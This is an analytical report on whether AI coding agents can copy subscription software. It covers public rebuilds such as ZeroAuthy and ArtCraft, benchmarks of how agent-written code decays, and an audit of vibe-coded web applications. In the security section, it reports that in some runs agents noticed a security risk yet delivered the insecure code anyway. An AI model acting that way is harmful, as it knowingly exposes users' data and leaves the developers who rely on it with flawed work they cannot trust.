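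Public code partly makes up for companies' selective reporting. It doesn't reveal any failed projects they left out, but it lets outsiders test the ones they reported, for example by checking whether a compiler can build Linux. Outsiders corrected the initial impression of Cursor's browser within two days, but nobody outside OpenAI can check its internal product in this way.

| Build | Time | How agents could tell what was wrong | Reported cost |
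|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's C compiler | Two weeks | Test suites and comparison with GCC | Just under $20,000 |
| Cursor's browser | About a week for the main run | Web standards, reference images and compiler errors | Trillions of tokens, no price |
| Cursor's SQLite rebuild | 80% of tests in four hours with Grok 4.5 | The manual | $1,339 to $10,565 |
| OpenAI's internal product | Five months | Tests, logs, reviews by agents and engineers' judgement | None given |

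The compiler and the SQLite rebuild support the claim that agents can do very large software tasks when the required behaviour is already clear and a computer can check it. Carlini gives no human time for the compiler, but one skilled person would very likely need many weeks to write it. Cursor's browser adds little evidence beyond showing that a swarm of agents can work for a week without the code becoming unworkable.

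OpenAI's internal product is the most relevant of the four to Citrini's claim, because developers directed the agents and people used the result. But it took a team of AI specialists five months, and they were designing something new rather than copying a product that customers already rent. The browser that embedding-shapes built in three days is closer to what one competent developer might do in a short time, and embedding-shapes doesn't sell the tools. However, a basic browser is much simpler than a help desk with many users and permissions.

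None of the builds required agents to discover anything new. Lattner found nothing novel in the compiler, and SQLite's manual already described what the copy should do. The more original work was in organising the agents, and people made the important decisions about that. Carlini thought of using GCC to divide the Linux problem, and Lin redesigned his swarm several times after watching it fail.

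## What have developers and firms outside the AI labs rebuilt?

Developers outside the AI labs have fully replaced small services and built partial copies of much larger products. The rebuild closest to Citrini's claim is a copy of Auth0, a service that handles logins for other companies' apps. It reached a first release candidate about three weeks after its code went public, and it passes an outside test of its login functions. One anonymous account wrote most of it. Its developers still advise against using it for real logins.

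In all these cases, a person directed the agents and decided which functions mattered, as Citrini's claim assumes. The drawback is that the same person usually decides whether the copy works.

### A testimonials page in 20 minutes

The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, displays praise from LinkedIn and X on its website. For four years its author paid $120 a year for Shoutout.io, a small service that stored and displayed these testimonials. He logged in about once a year. When he needed an invoice, the billing page was broken, and customer support sent him a broken link.

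According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code*, replacing the testimonials service took exactly 20 minutes with Codex. Codex first planned to move the testimonials into the website's own code. The author changed the plan to put them in a separate file, rejected Codex's first layout, tested the page and put it online.

The first year's saving alone pays for those 20 minutes unless his time costs more than $360 an hour. He also actually cancelled the subscription, and he had been sceptical that AI would kill subscription software, so his account is more credible than an enthusiast's would be.

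But he stresses that he rebuilt only the features he used in Shoutout, which has at least ten times as many. To add a testimonial, he now asks an agent to edit the file and checks the result himself, which wouldn't suit a marketing department. The subscription cost about 1/4,000 as much as the $500,000 contract in Citrini's story.

### Linear, from a recording of its network traffic

Linear is a project tracker, so it is much closer to a mid-market product. Martin Alderson chose it because people replying to his earlier articles kept saying an agent might copy a simple product but could never copy Linear.

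Alderson opened Linear in his browser and recorded all the traffic between the browser and Linear's servers while he clicked through the main features. He then gave the recording to Claude Code and asked it to work out how the product looked and behaved. Several agents built the pages and the server together. Their first version was full of bugs, but it improved dramatically once he insisted on automated tests. After that, he asked the agents a few times to find placeholder content and replace it with working functions.

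Alderson's rebuild took about 20 prompts over a couple of evenings. It used a few million tokens, which his $200-a-month Claude subscription more than covered. He calls the result a "pretty faithful clone", with most of the key functions working and the data saved in a database.

According to a footnote in his post, the software lacks logins, real-time collaboration, and real data in some of the views. These are major gaps in a tool for coordinating a team. Without logins, for example, it can't record who moved a task or wrote a comment.

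Alderson doubts that any of this would be hard to add. He is probably right about logins but less likely to be right about real-time collaboration, since the agents in SWE-Marathon-Ext did much worse with simultaneous requests than with logins.

The recording also contained thousands of Linear's style and JavaScript files, which make up the part of the program that runs in the browser. They were in a compressed form that is hard for people to read but that an agent can analyse. Alderson's statement that the copy required no source code is therefore true only of the server. His agents had more information about the original program than those in MirrorCode.

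He never released the copy, so nobody else can test it. He estimates that "a couple of motivated engineers" could reach production quality in a few weeks or months. This is close to Citrini's claim, but it is a guess about the part of the work he didn't do.

### A manufacturer that is replacing all its software

The boldest case is a 70-person company in Hong Kong that develops and makes consumer electronics. An analyst at the research firm Forrester met its managing director at a meetup and describes his project in *When Code Is Free, What's Left To Sell?* The director is replacing the company's software for accounting, inventory, personnel, customer records and its help desk, and plans to replace its online shop afterwards. He uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, and never reads the code.

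For the personnel system, Claude interviewed the human resources manager for two hours about how the company handles attendance, leave, onboarding and reporting. Claude turned the interview into requirements, split them into tasks and put the tasks on a board for Codex. The company had a working system 48 hours later.

Here an agent wrote the requirements after a two-hour interview with somebody who knew the work, whereas the agents in SaaSBench started from a long, ready-made specification. The interview was needed because the company wanted a system that fitted its own way of working and didn't have to match anyone else's product.

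The director says he is saving tens of thousands of dollars a month in licences and transaction fees. His agents use 250 million tokens a day through three Claude Max subscriptions and one Codex subscription. At the roughly $550 per billion tokens reported for MirrorCode, this usage would cost about $4,000 a month, and his subscriptions probably cost much less. The AI bill is therefore small compared with the claimed saving, though this leaves out his own time.

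The saving is harder to judge. Even $20,000 a month would be nearly $290 per employee, which is a lot for office software. Transaction fees may account for much of it. If those fees come from the online shop, which he hasn't replaced yet, he is still paying them and has made only part of the saving.

Forrester's account relies on what the director told the analyst, and it mentions no outside check of the software. "Working" could mean anything from software that staff have used for months to software that opened without errors. Most of the Rippling copies in SWE-Marathon-Ext miscalculated employees' leave. A director who never reads the code would notice such a mistake only if he tested for it or an employee complained.

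If the story is accurate, it goes further than Citrini's claim in one respect, because the company is actually dropping its vendors. But it is a single second-hand report about an unusually capable manager, whom Forrester describes as an early adopter.

The consultancy Thoughtworks reports a larger build. *From specification to production* (Kartik, 2026) describes how agents turned plain-language requirements into a "production-grade enterprise platform" in four weeks. That timing fits the claim well, but "production-grade" is Thoughtworks' own description, and the firm sells this kind of work. Like OpenAI's internal product, the project started from requirements, so it supports the claim about copying only if those requirements described software a company would otherwise rent.

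### OccupySaaS and its copy of Auth0

Public projects are easier to check. OccupySaaS presents itself as a protest movement of laid-off engineers who copy expensive subscription software and give the copies away. According to its own *They laid us off. We're rebuilding their SaaS* (2026), OccupySaaS published the code for ZeroAuthy, its replacement for Auth0, on 14 October 2026. SalesCompel, a copy of the customer database Salesforce, followed a day later.

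Cornelißen (2026), in *OccupySaaS baut Auth0 und Salesforce nach*, concludes that the OccupySaaS collective is mainly one person with agents and a handful of helpers. He found that a single account had made about 1,200 of the nearly 1,300 commits, or saved changes, in the ZeroAuthy repository. This makes the project better evidence for Citrini's claim, which is about one developer.

The method suits agents well. Someone turns Auth0's public documentation, open login standards and the observable behaviour of its software libraries into a written specification, and agents then write the code from that specification alone. The project tests the copy, ZeroAuthy, by running Auth0's own libraries against it. Any app that uses Auth0 contains one of these libraries, so if the library works unchanged with ZeroAuthy, the app's developer should be able to switch by changing an address. The libraries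 do a similar job to the visible tests in MirrorCode.

ZeroAuthy reached its first release candidate on 5 November. By then it supported logins with a password or a Google or Microsoft account, one-time codes by email and text message, and most of the functions for managing users and roles. In the project's notes, Cornelißen lists seven of Auth0's libraries and tools as working with ZeroAuthy unchanged.

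On 18 October the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the widely used login standard OpenID Connect, listed ZeroAuthy as certified for three profiles of that standard. To be listed, a server has to pass the Foundation's test suite. This outside check is much stronger evidence than a demonstration, but it covers only the standard, not everything Auth0 does on top of it.

ZeroAuthy doesn't yet support passkeys, which replace passwords, or SAML, which lets employees sign in to outside services with their company account. It also lacks logins through Apple, GitHub and Facebook. Whether these are core functions depends on the customer. A start-up whose users log in with Google could manage without them, but a company that spends $500,000 a year on logins would almost certainly need SAML.

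I would count ZeroAuthy as meeting the claim for a small customer and missing it for a large one.

 

The work may have taken longer than three weeks. That count starts on the day the code became public, and certification only four days later suggests that some of the work was done earlier. Nobody has published the developer's hours or the cost of the agents. The job may also have been easier than most, because open standards define much of what a login server does, and other people have built compatible ones. AuthHero's *Auth0 Compatibility*, for example, describes another server that works with Auth0's libraries.

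Legouge (2026), in *Ils nous ont licenciés, on reconstruit leurs logiciels*, reports that OccupySaaS produced more than 150,000 lines of code in three weeks, with Claude as co-author of nearly two thirds of the changes. The project promises that a human reviews every change before it joins the main code. If one person did most of that reviewing, working eight hours a day without a day off, they had to read about 15 lines a minute. Some of those lines are probably tests and documentation, but that is still very fast for reviewing software that protects other people's accounts. The project calls the release an "early preview".

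SalesCompel is far behind. By late November it could create and edit accounts and contacts and answer simple queries, which Cornelißen judges too little for everyday use. It had been public for almost exactly as long as ZeroAuthy. The developer may have spent less time on it, but Salesforce is also a much bigger product, and there is no open standard for how a sales database should behave.

### ArtCraft's copies of Photoshop, Figma and Acrobat

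ArtCraft attracted much more attention. On 3 October 2026, Brandon Thomas, a former engineer at the payments company Square, announced replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop and Acrobat. He built them with Claude Opus 5.5, according to Ardan Labs' *AI Cloned Adobe's Software* (2026). *Crafting Apps* (2026), a Korean summary of the code repositories, dates the first commits in all seven to 30 September and 1 October.

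It is unclear how many people were involved. Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude* credits one developer, while ArtCraft's *Capable open source tools* refers to a team. Agents did most of the work on at least one of the programs. The developers of FilmCraft, the video editor, told their agents to ask a person about matters such as spending money, personal data and publishing changes, and to decide nearly everything else themselves.

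Thomas first predicted roughly 100% parity with Adobe within a month. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that he then told readers of the forum Hacker News that the project was "not anywhere close to ready". The project's roadmap at that point estimated another 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours to full parity, which would take one agent running day and night three to six months. Sixteen agents could do it in 6 to 11 days, but only if the work divided perfectly among them, and Carlini's compiler project showed how quickly such a division can break down.

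The developers publish two figures for PhotoCraft, the copy of Photoshop. One is the share of Photoshop's features that exist in some form, and the other is how ready the program is for professional work:

| Date in 2026 | Features present | Ready for professional work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | 60–70% | 25–35% |
| Mid-October | Not given here | About 45% |
| Late November | About 76% | About 46% |

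*When rebuilding software gets cheap* (Neely, 2026) gives the November figures and adds that the founder had just told a conference the copy had passed 60% feature parity. That is below the project's own figure for features and well above its figure for readiness, and Neely doesn't explain how the founder arrived at it. All of these numbers are the builders' own estimates. Still, if they updated both project figures, readiness hardly changed in six weeks while the list of features kept growing. The month Thomas had predicted for full parity had long passed.

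Reviewers found a similar gap. Popular AI's *ArtCraft review* (2026) tested the programs about two weeks after the first commits. PhotoCraft could do real image editing, VectorCraft could handle ordinary illustration work, and PdfCraft, the copy of Acrobat, could do useful everyday tasks. The copies of After Effects and InDesign had many familiar commands, but core professional workflows failed. Ardan Labs' summary of Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* also reports problems with colour profiles, precise masks and high-resolution video. FilmCraft, the copy of Premiere Pro, couldn't open or save Premiere Pro project files.

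A good result on a file compatibility test can be misleading. ArtCraft advertises that its *PhotoCraft* can open and save 134 of 135 real Photoshop files without changing a byte. Popular AI nevertheless considers the handling of Photoshop files, especially complex ones, PhotoCraft's biggest weakness for professional use. Both can be right, because a program can save a file perfectly by copying back the parts it doesn't understand, which doesn't help a designer who needs to edit those parts.

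The site still labels the copies of Photoshop, Figma and Acrobat "early alpha". Figma is the most relevant to Citrini's claim because it is the only one of the three that people mainly use as a shared online service. Popular AI describes ArtCraft's programs as working on local files. If that includes FigCraft, the copy of Figma, then FigCraft avoids much of the difficulty of letting a whole team edit one design at once.

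Photoshop, by contrast, is far larger than a mid-market product, so failing to match it in eight weeks doesn't show that a developer would fail to rebuild a help desk. PdfCraft and VectorCraft are better tests. Both could do ordinary jobs within about two weeks, which is impressive, but neither has to handle the logins, permissions and simultaneous users of a typical SaaS product.

### How the cases compare

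| Product copied | Builder | Human effort | Time taken | Cost | Users | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoutout's testimonials display | The Pragmatic Engineer's author | 20 minutes at most | 20 minutes | Unknown | Visitors to one website | The author |
| Linear | Martin Alderson | About 20 prompts | A couple of evenings | Part of a $200-a-month plan | None | Alderson |
| Personnel software | Managing director of a 70-person firm | A two-hour interview, plus the director's time | 48 hours | Part of four AI subscriptions | That firm | No known outside check |
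| Auth0 | OccupySaaS, mostly one account | Unknown | About three weeks from public code to release candidate | Unknown | Unknown | OpenID Foundation's test suite, for the login standard only |
| Seven Adobe programs | Brandon Thomas and ArtCraft | Unknown | Unfinished after eight weeks | Unknown | 1.7 million downloads a day across 17 programs, by ArtCraft's count | Popular AI and Creative Bloq |

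The download figure is a poor measure of how many people use ArtCraft. Its launcher installs all the programs and keeps them up to date, and new versions come out often. If the count includes updates, one person with all 17 programs could add 17 downloads in a day.

Only the two rebuilds that served a single customer replaced a paid subscription. The Pragmatic Engineer says that rebuilding a whole product still feels much harder than rebuilding the parts you use yourself. A company knows which functions its staff use and can skip the rest. OccupySaaS and ArtCraft are meant for everyone who uses the original, so each missing login method or file format rules out some potential users.

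This makes a private rebuild easier than the phrase "core functionality" suggests, because one customer may need only a small part of the product. It also makes such rebuilds harder to learn from. The Hong Kong personnel system, for example, might suit the firm's 70 employees perfectly but be useless to another company.

### The rebuilds nobody writes about

We can't estimate from these cases how often rebuilds succeed, because developers who succeed may be more likely to write about it. Suppose 100 developers try to copy a product and 30 succeed. If ten of those 30 and two of the 70 who failed write about it, readers will find 12 posts, ten of them success stories. They may conclude that five in six attempts succeed, when the true rate is 30%.

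Developers very likely report their successes more often than their failures. Someone who replaces a subscription in 20 minutes has a good story, while someone who gives up after a weekend and renews usually has nothing to post. Alderson's copy would probably have been discussed much less if the agents had never got past their first, bug-ridden version.

Some successes also go unreported. Alderson notes that copying a product from its network traffic could breach the vendor's terms of service, which gives companies a reason not to publicize it. Forrester learned about the Hong Kong manufacturer only because its analyst happened to meet the director. The number of similar cases is unknown.

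This bias is weaker when builders announce their projects before finishing them. Thomas couldn't quietly drop his one-month forecast, and anyone can see how little of SalesCompel exists compared with ZeroAuthy. Announcing early also exposes faults that a private builder might never find. When the internet company Cloudflare used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for making websites, in a week, people found several critical vulnerabilities in its version within days. Ayende writes in *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects* that some were copies of holes the Next.js developers had already fixed.

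ZeroAuthy comes close to proving that one developer can make such a copy, but nobody has published figures on how often these attempts fail.

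## Does agent-built software hold up when it is changed, attacked and used?

Agent-built software often holds up badly unless somebody keeps testing it. When agents extend their own programs, mistakes from earlier changes stay in the code and make later changes more likely to fail. Many web applications that agents built almost alone also have security holes. Agents can help with both problems, but so far they seem better at finding faults than at fixing them.

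Suppose a company replaces its booking tool with a copy that passes every test. In the second year, the company opens an office in another time zone and wants managers to approve some bookings. Both changes affect code that already works. By then the tool has 400 users, up from the five who first tried it, and a former employee may still have a login. The tests written for the first version don't cover the changes, the larger number of users or the old login.

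Most of the agents behind the 2026 claims date from late 2025 or later, so hardly anything they built has been maintained through a second year. Researchers therefore simulate long-term maintenance with a series of changes that an agent makes within hours.

### What happens when agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. The agent writes a program for the first stage of each problem and extends it at each later one. Every stage starts a new session, so the agent has its old code but no memory of writing it. It never sees the tests.

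In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to handle Python code. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote rules for Python throughout its program has to rewrite much of it twice, which it could have avoided by keeping those rules in a separate part and adding rules for each new language there.

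The best model in the paper, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, and no agent got through all the stages of any problem. On less strict measures, GPT-5.5 passed all the tests of core functions at 66.8% of stages, and all the tests of newly requested behaviour, including unusual cases, at 28.1%. So at nearly half of the stages where it passed all the tests of new behaviour, it failed at least one test of behaviour from an earlier stage.

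Newer models have barely improved on this. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 14.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 13.3% on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. GPT-5.5 passed 29 stages and GPT-6 Astra passed 32. Such different models score almost the same, so some tests may require things that no agent could reasonably guess from the specification, although Orlanski and colleagues checked that every problem was solvable in principle.

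They also measured how the code itself changed. One measure, which they call erosion, captures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions. It starts from the number of separate paths through each function, which rises with every "if" the agent adds:

mass = paths × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with more than 10 paths / mass of all functions

A program might have one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the ten small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 50%. If the agent keeps adding new cases to the large function, erosion rises.

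Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' attempts. It averaged 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code was also 2.3 times as verbose, meaning that more of its lines were duplicated or wasteful. The human projects deteriorated too, but less often: erosion rose in 53% of them. (The verbosity figure is somewhat unfair to agents, because Orlanski and colleagues drew up their list of wasteful patterns partly from code that agents had written.)

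An instruction to avoid such code cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, which is below the human average, and brought its verbosity close to the human level. But the share of stages at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

### Is the code messy or just wrong?

Agents may fail later stages of SlopCodeBench because their code is hard to work with, because it already contains errors, or because those stages are harder, and the benchmark can't separate these causes. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates them using 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from their own earlier work, with the same instructions and hidden tests.

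Agents' completion rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. When a task counted only if all the earlier tests also passed, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

Nearly all of the damage came from existing errors. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's code was failing an earlier test before the next task began, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with all tests passing. In the other third, agents succeeded about equally often whether they started from their own code (56.6%) or the developers' code (54.3%).

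This is good news for a company that keeps its tests and runs them all after every change. The agents in the experiment never saw the tests and nobody told them what was broken, so they had little chance to fix it. A developer who turns each complaint into a permanent test would stop many of these errors from accumulating.

However, the result may not extend to years of changes. No sequence went beyond three changes, and the developers' own version of a typical change altered 17 lines, so problems that build up slowly might not have shown. Pan and colleagues also used two lighter models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but stronger models break things too. In *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which includes Opus 4.6, agents broke something that had worked before in 12 to 30% of attempts at 20 long tasks.

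Real products also need changes much larger than 17 lines. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the release notes for the next version of an established Python project and asked them to produce that version. The 48 tasks come from seven projects. On average, the human developers edited 21 files per release, and 874 tests check the result of each task.

GPT-5.2 completed 23% of these tasks, compared with 73% of the single bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Le and colleagues report GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result, but their table lists 39.6% for the Chinese model GLM-4.7 in one scaffold and 4.2% in another. With only 48 tasks and such a large gap between scaffolds, the exact ranking means little. Agents more clearly struggled with larger releases. Those that no agent completed combined about 15 developer contributions on average, while the easiest combined fewer than two.

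SWE-EVO tests agents on one large change to code that people wrote, so it can't show whether agents' own code decays. It also stopped agents after 100 steps or model calls, and the models it tested are several generations old, so current agents would probably do better.

### What would a maintainer accept?

Tests can miss faults that an experienced developer would object to. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tries to measure these with a benchmark called FrontierCode. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote tasks from their own code, spending over 40 hours on each. (A maintainer decides which changes a project accepts.)

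For each task, the maintainer lists requirements a change must meet to be accepted, such as producing the right result and leaving unrelated files alone. Other items, such as readability, earn points but are not required. A change that misses any requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all items, required or not, that it satisfies.

One task is to write a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output looked the same as if every line had gone through the function, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would reach it. The maintainer treated this as a blocking fault.

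Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) uses larger tasks from more projects and has 43% more blocking requirements. Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%.

Those scores can understate the share of changes that are good enough to merge. Opus 5.5 must have met all the blocking requirements on at least 45.5% of its attempts, because no change can score above 100%. If the attempts that met them earned 85% of the points on average, the true share would be about 54%. A person would then have to correct or reject roughly half of the best model's changes.

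Cognition has a commercial interest in the comparison. It also planned to keep the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check. The standard may be higher than the one human contributors meet. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because reviewers kept finding unusual cases it had missed. Cognition gives no score for human contributors.

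A company with an in-house booking tool should care about the faults Cognition groups under thoroughness, such as fixing a bug in one place and leaving the same bug in another, even if it doesn't care whether outsiders would admire its code. Incomplete fixes like this are dangerous when the bug affects security.

### Flaws in live applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications in which agents had written at least 90% of the code. Building software by describing what you want and barely looking at the code is often called vibe coding. Deng and colleagues picked 200 applications at random from the web applications that were live on the internet.

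Two AI agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports. Removing duplicates and problems that the coding agents hadn't introduced left 2,125. Another agent then tried harmless attacks on the live sites, and two of the researchers examined the remaining reports. They kept a flaw only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it.

That left 1,186 flaws, and 91% of the applications had at least one. Two-thirds of the flaws were of high or critical severity. The most common kind, present in 64% of the applications, let users see or do things they shouldn't. Agents made the same mistake in most of the Figma copies in SWE-Marathon-Ext.

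Some of the causes are very simple. One agent left a note in the login code to add a password check later, but never added one. Another wrote a check for new parts of a program but left 11 older entry points open. FrontierCode penalises this kind of half-finished fix.

One such mistake affected sites made with Lovable, a service that builds websites from a description. The databases behind the sites had inadequate rules about which records each visitor could read, so attackers could get at users' data without logging in, as Deng and colleagues recount. An official vulnerability record from 2025 rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. A mistake that an agent makes habitually can turn up in thousands of unrelated products, rather than only in one developer's.

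The audit's main weakness is that nobody put human-written applications through the same tests, and code that an amateur wrote in a week might do just as badly. OWASP, an organisation that tracks web security, finds access flaws in only 3.7% of applications, but Deng and colleagues warn that this figure and the audit's come from very different methods. Other comparisons are weak or unclear. According to *VibeGuard* (2026), CodeRabbit, a vendor in this market, counted 1.7 times the usual number of problems in AI-generated code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that two experiments with programmers who used AI assistants reached partly conflicting conclusions.

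Citrini's claim is about a competent developer, who would presumably do better than someone who never reads the code. A second experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests what could help. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each application to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They ran each setup three times per flaw.

| Setup | Runs in which the flaw came back |
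|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a short, non-expert request | 25.7% |
| The same, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| The same, plus a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| The same, plus a request to review the changes | 23.8% |
| A detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Short request, weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Short request, stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |

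Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate at which the flaw came back, and using a stronger model made no difference. A detailed technical request nearly doubled the rate. Deng and colleagues think this is because the agent followed the technical instructions literally and used its own judgement less. A developer who specifies everything except security may therefore get a less secure program than an amateur who specifies almost nothing. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the agent had noticed the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway.

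An 11% rate is still too high for an application with many places where a flaw could occur. If there are six such places and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.89^6, or about 50%. With the short request, the chance is 83%. These figures are rough because the 70 flaws aren't a representative sample and the experiment didn't count new flaws.

### Everyday use

None of these studies follows software through months of real work. OpenAI's internal product comes closer. Its engineers spent Fridays, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up poor code until agents took over most of that work.

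Faults that occur only when two people act at once, such as double-booking, become much more common as the number of users grows. Ten users form 45 possible pairs, while 100 users form 4,950, or 110 times as many. If every pair is equally likely to cause the fault, one that happens once a year in a team of ten would happen about twice a week in a company of 100. A trial with a few colleagues would almost certainly not reveal it.

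Shipping more changes can also cause more outages, even if each change is as safe as before. Suppose one change in 50 causes an outage. A team that ships 20 changes a month will have one outage every two and a half months. If agents help it ship 100, it will have two a month. Its reviewers will have a fifth as much time for each change, unless the company hires more reviewers or lets agents review changes.

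Reading a program's code more carefully wouldn't prevent every incident. The head of Claude Code at Anthropic said in late 2025 that the tool had written all of his contributions to it. *VibeGuard* attributes a later leak from Claude Code to the packaging configuration, the settings that control what goes into a release, and found no faulty line of application code involved. People make this mistake too, so the leak isn't much evidence against agents, but it shows that a program can pass all its tests and still have a serious security flaw.

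### How much can cheap testing and repair offset?

Agents are good at finding flaws. The method used in the security audit found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice application, though skilled people still had to sort real flaws from false alarms. The audit used 2.85 billion tokens for 200 applications. At the roughly $550 per billion reported for MirrorCode, that is about $8 in tokens per application, though prices vary by model. Few small companies could previously have afforded any audit of this kind.

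Attackers can buy the same audit for $8. Their job is harder if they can't see the source code, and harder still if the program runs only inside a company's network. An in-house copy of help desk software is therefore safer to build than a public online shop or a login service.

Agents are less impressive at repairing software. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 leading models on 61 tasks in which a simulated development process adds requirements and reports what is still broken. The best model eventually completed 72.1% of the tasks, but across all the models, only 15.4% of failed stages recovered within two rounds of correction. Some repairs were incomplete and others broke something else. A developer will probably have to ask for a fix more than twice, and check each time that the old functions still work.

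Agents seem to do less harm when they make modest changes to an existing project. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.5% of agents' "silent" pull requests (proposed changes that drew no discussion) did not change the number of security flaws. This is weak evidence about whole products, where the agent also decides what each user is allowed to see.

A company can also throw the code away and start again. At prices like the $251 for gotree, a new version may cost less than cleaning up the old one. But gotree came with tests, whereas after two years an in-house booking tool will have dozens of rules that people added after complaints and never wrote down. Unless each rule has a test, the new version will probably bring back some of the old complaints.

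## Is a copy of the core functions enough to replace the product?

A copy of the core functions can be enough for a small company that uses only part of a product. Larger companies have more to lose by leaving, because they also pay the vendor to look after years of data, keep the service running and take responsibility when it fails. In the example below, replacing a $500,000 subscription saves about 12% over three years, so a 12% discount from the vendor would save as much.

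### What the subscription covers besides functions

After a developer copies a help desk's ticket queue and screens, the company still has to move its old tickets, and even small moves take time. The software company Replicated took five weeks to switch from Salesforce, the market leader in customer databases, to a rival called Attio, according to *attio-migration*. The move involved just over 15,000 records and a sales team of four. It took that long even though AI agents did most of the data work and the new product already existed.

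Long-standing and larger customers have much more to move. Engine, a business travel company with about 1,000 employees, has used Salesforce for almost ten years, and one of its executives estimates that leaving would take at least a year. According to 李's *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*, a Chinese account of a report by the technology news site The Information, such customers keep adding their own rules for prices, product lists and promises to buyers. These rules have to move along with the data.

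The help desk also exchanges data with other software, such as the billing system and the staff chat. Each connection can break when the other program changes, and the vendor normally fixes the connections in its own product. The vendor also has people on call outside working hours, when the only developer who understands the copy may be unavailable or may have left for another job.

Many business customers want proof that their data is safe, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's controls. A vendor spreads the cost of audits over thousands of customers, as INSEAD Knowledge points out, while a company with its own system pays for them alone.

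It also has no vendor to sue. Curative, a health insurer in Texas, cancelled a $600,000-a-year Salesforce contract after building its own customer database. Activant's *So You Vibecoded Salesforce. Now What?* (2026) notes that the new system still falls under American health privacy law, still needs an audit trail and still exposes Curative to claims after a data breach. (Buying wouldn't have removed all of that risk, because vendors usually cap what they will pay.)

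### Was code ever the main barrier?

The case against the vendors is that they lose pricing power once customers can build the product themselves. When help desk software took a team of programmers a year to write, few customers could build their own, so the vendor could charge far more than the cost of serving them. If one developer can write it in weeks, customers can leave, and even those who stay can demand a lower price.

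David Hsu, chief executive of Retool (2026), argues that AI-built business applications have "become a threat to traditional SaaS". Curative's founder, Fred Turner, concedes that maintenance is one of the hardest parts but considers it worthwhile for most businesses of a reasonable size. According to 李, OpenAI executives told investors in early 2026 that they expected the company's future products to replace software from Salesforce, Workday, Adobe and Atlassian. Hsu and OpenAI sell alternatives to traditional SaaS, and Turner is defending a decision he has already made.

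The opposing case is that customers were mainly paying for things other than the core functions. *Software is Dead?!* (2026), by the investment firm Activant, offers Oracle as a good precedent. Oracle built its business on relational databases, and free ones have existed since the mid-1990s. Its annual revenue is still close to $70 billion, because big customers trusted it, found it costly to leave and bought applications bundled with the database. But Oracle had to expand into those applications, and companies that built on free databases won many of the smaller and newer customers. If business software follows the same pattern, vendors will keep most of their existing customers but lose much of the growth.

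Srini Tallapragada, Salesforce's president, says that large customers try building for themselves and then find they can't get the reliability and security they need. Salesforce has a stake in this. Semafor's *Starbucks starts vibe coding enterprise stack* reports that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who doesn't sell business software, also expects large enterprises to change slowly. Bobby Mukherjee runs Loka, an IT consultancy that could presumably earn money from building replacements, but he usually advises clients to keep their subscriptions because a replacement takes engineers away from work that sets the business apart.

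That may be why even Anthropic is hiring Salesforce developers, as Martin points out in *Why Vibe-Coded CRMs Are Not the End of Salesforce*. Anthropic could surely build a customer database, but its engineers have more important work to do.

Activant itself has become less certain. It had expected health insurers to be among the last to build their own systems. Now that Curative has built one, Activant asks whether regulation protected vendors only by making software expensive to build. Curative hasn't yet reported taking its system through a regulatory audit.

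### Working out a $500,000 renewal

How much of the cost is code? Take a company with a few hundred employees, some engineers of its own and a $500,000 annual contract, like the executive in Citrini's story. Every figure in the table is an assumption:

- An engineer costs $250,000 a year, including taxes and benefits.
- Two engineers build the replacement in three months. That is six months of work in total, against up to 16 for the Seattle Seawolves, a rugby club whose four engineers took four months to replace Salesforce and a ticketing system.
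- Model use during the build costs $20,000, about as much as Anthropic's C compiler.
- One engineer then maintains the system and helps its users.
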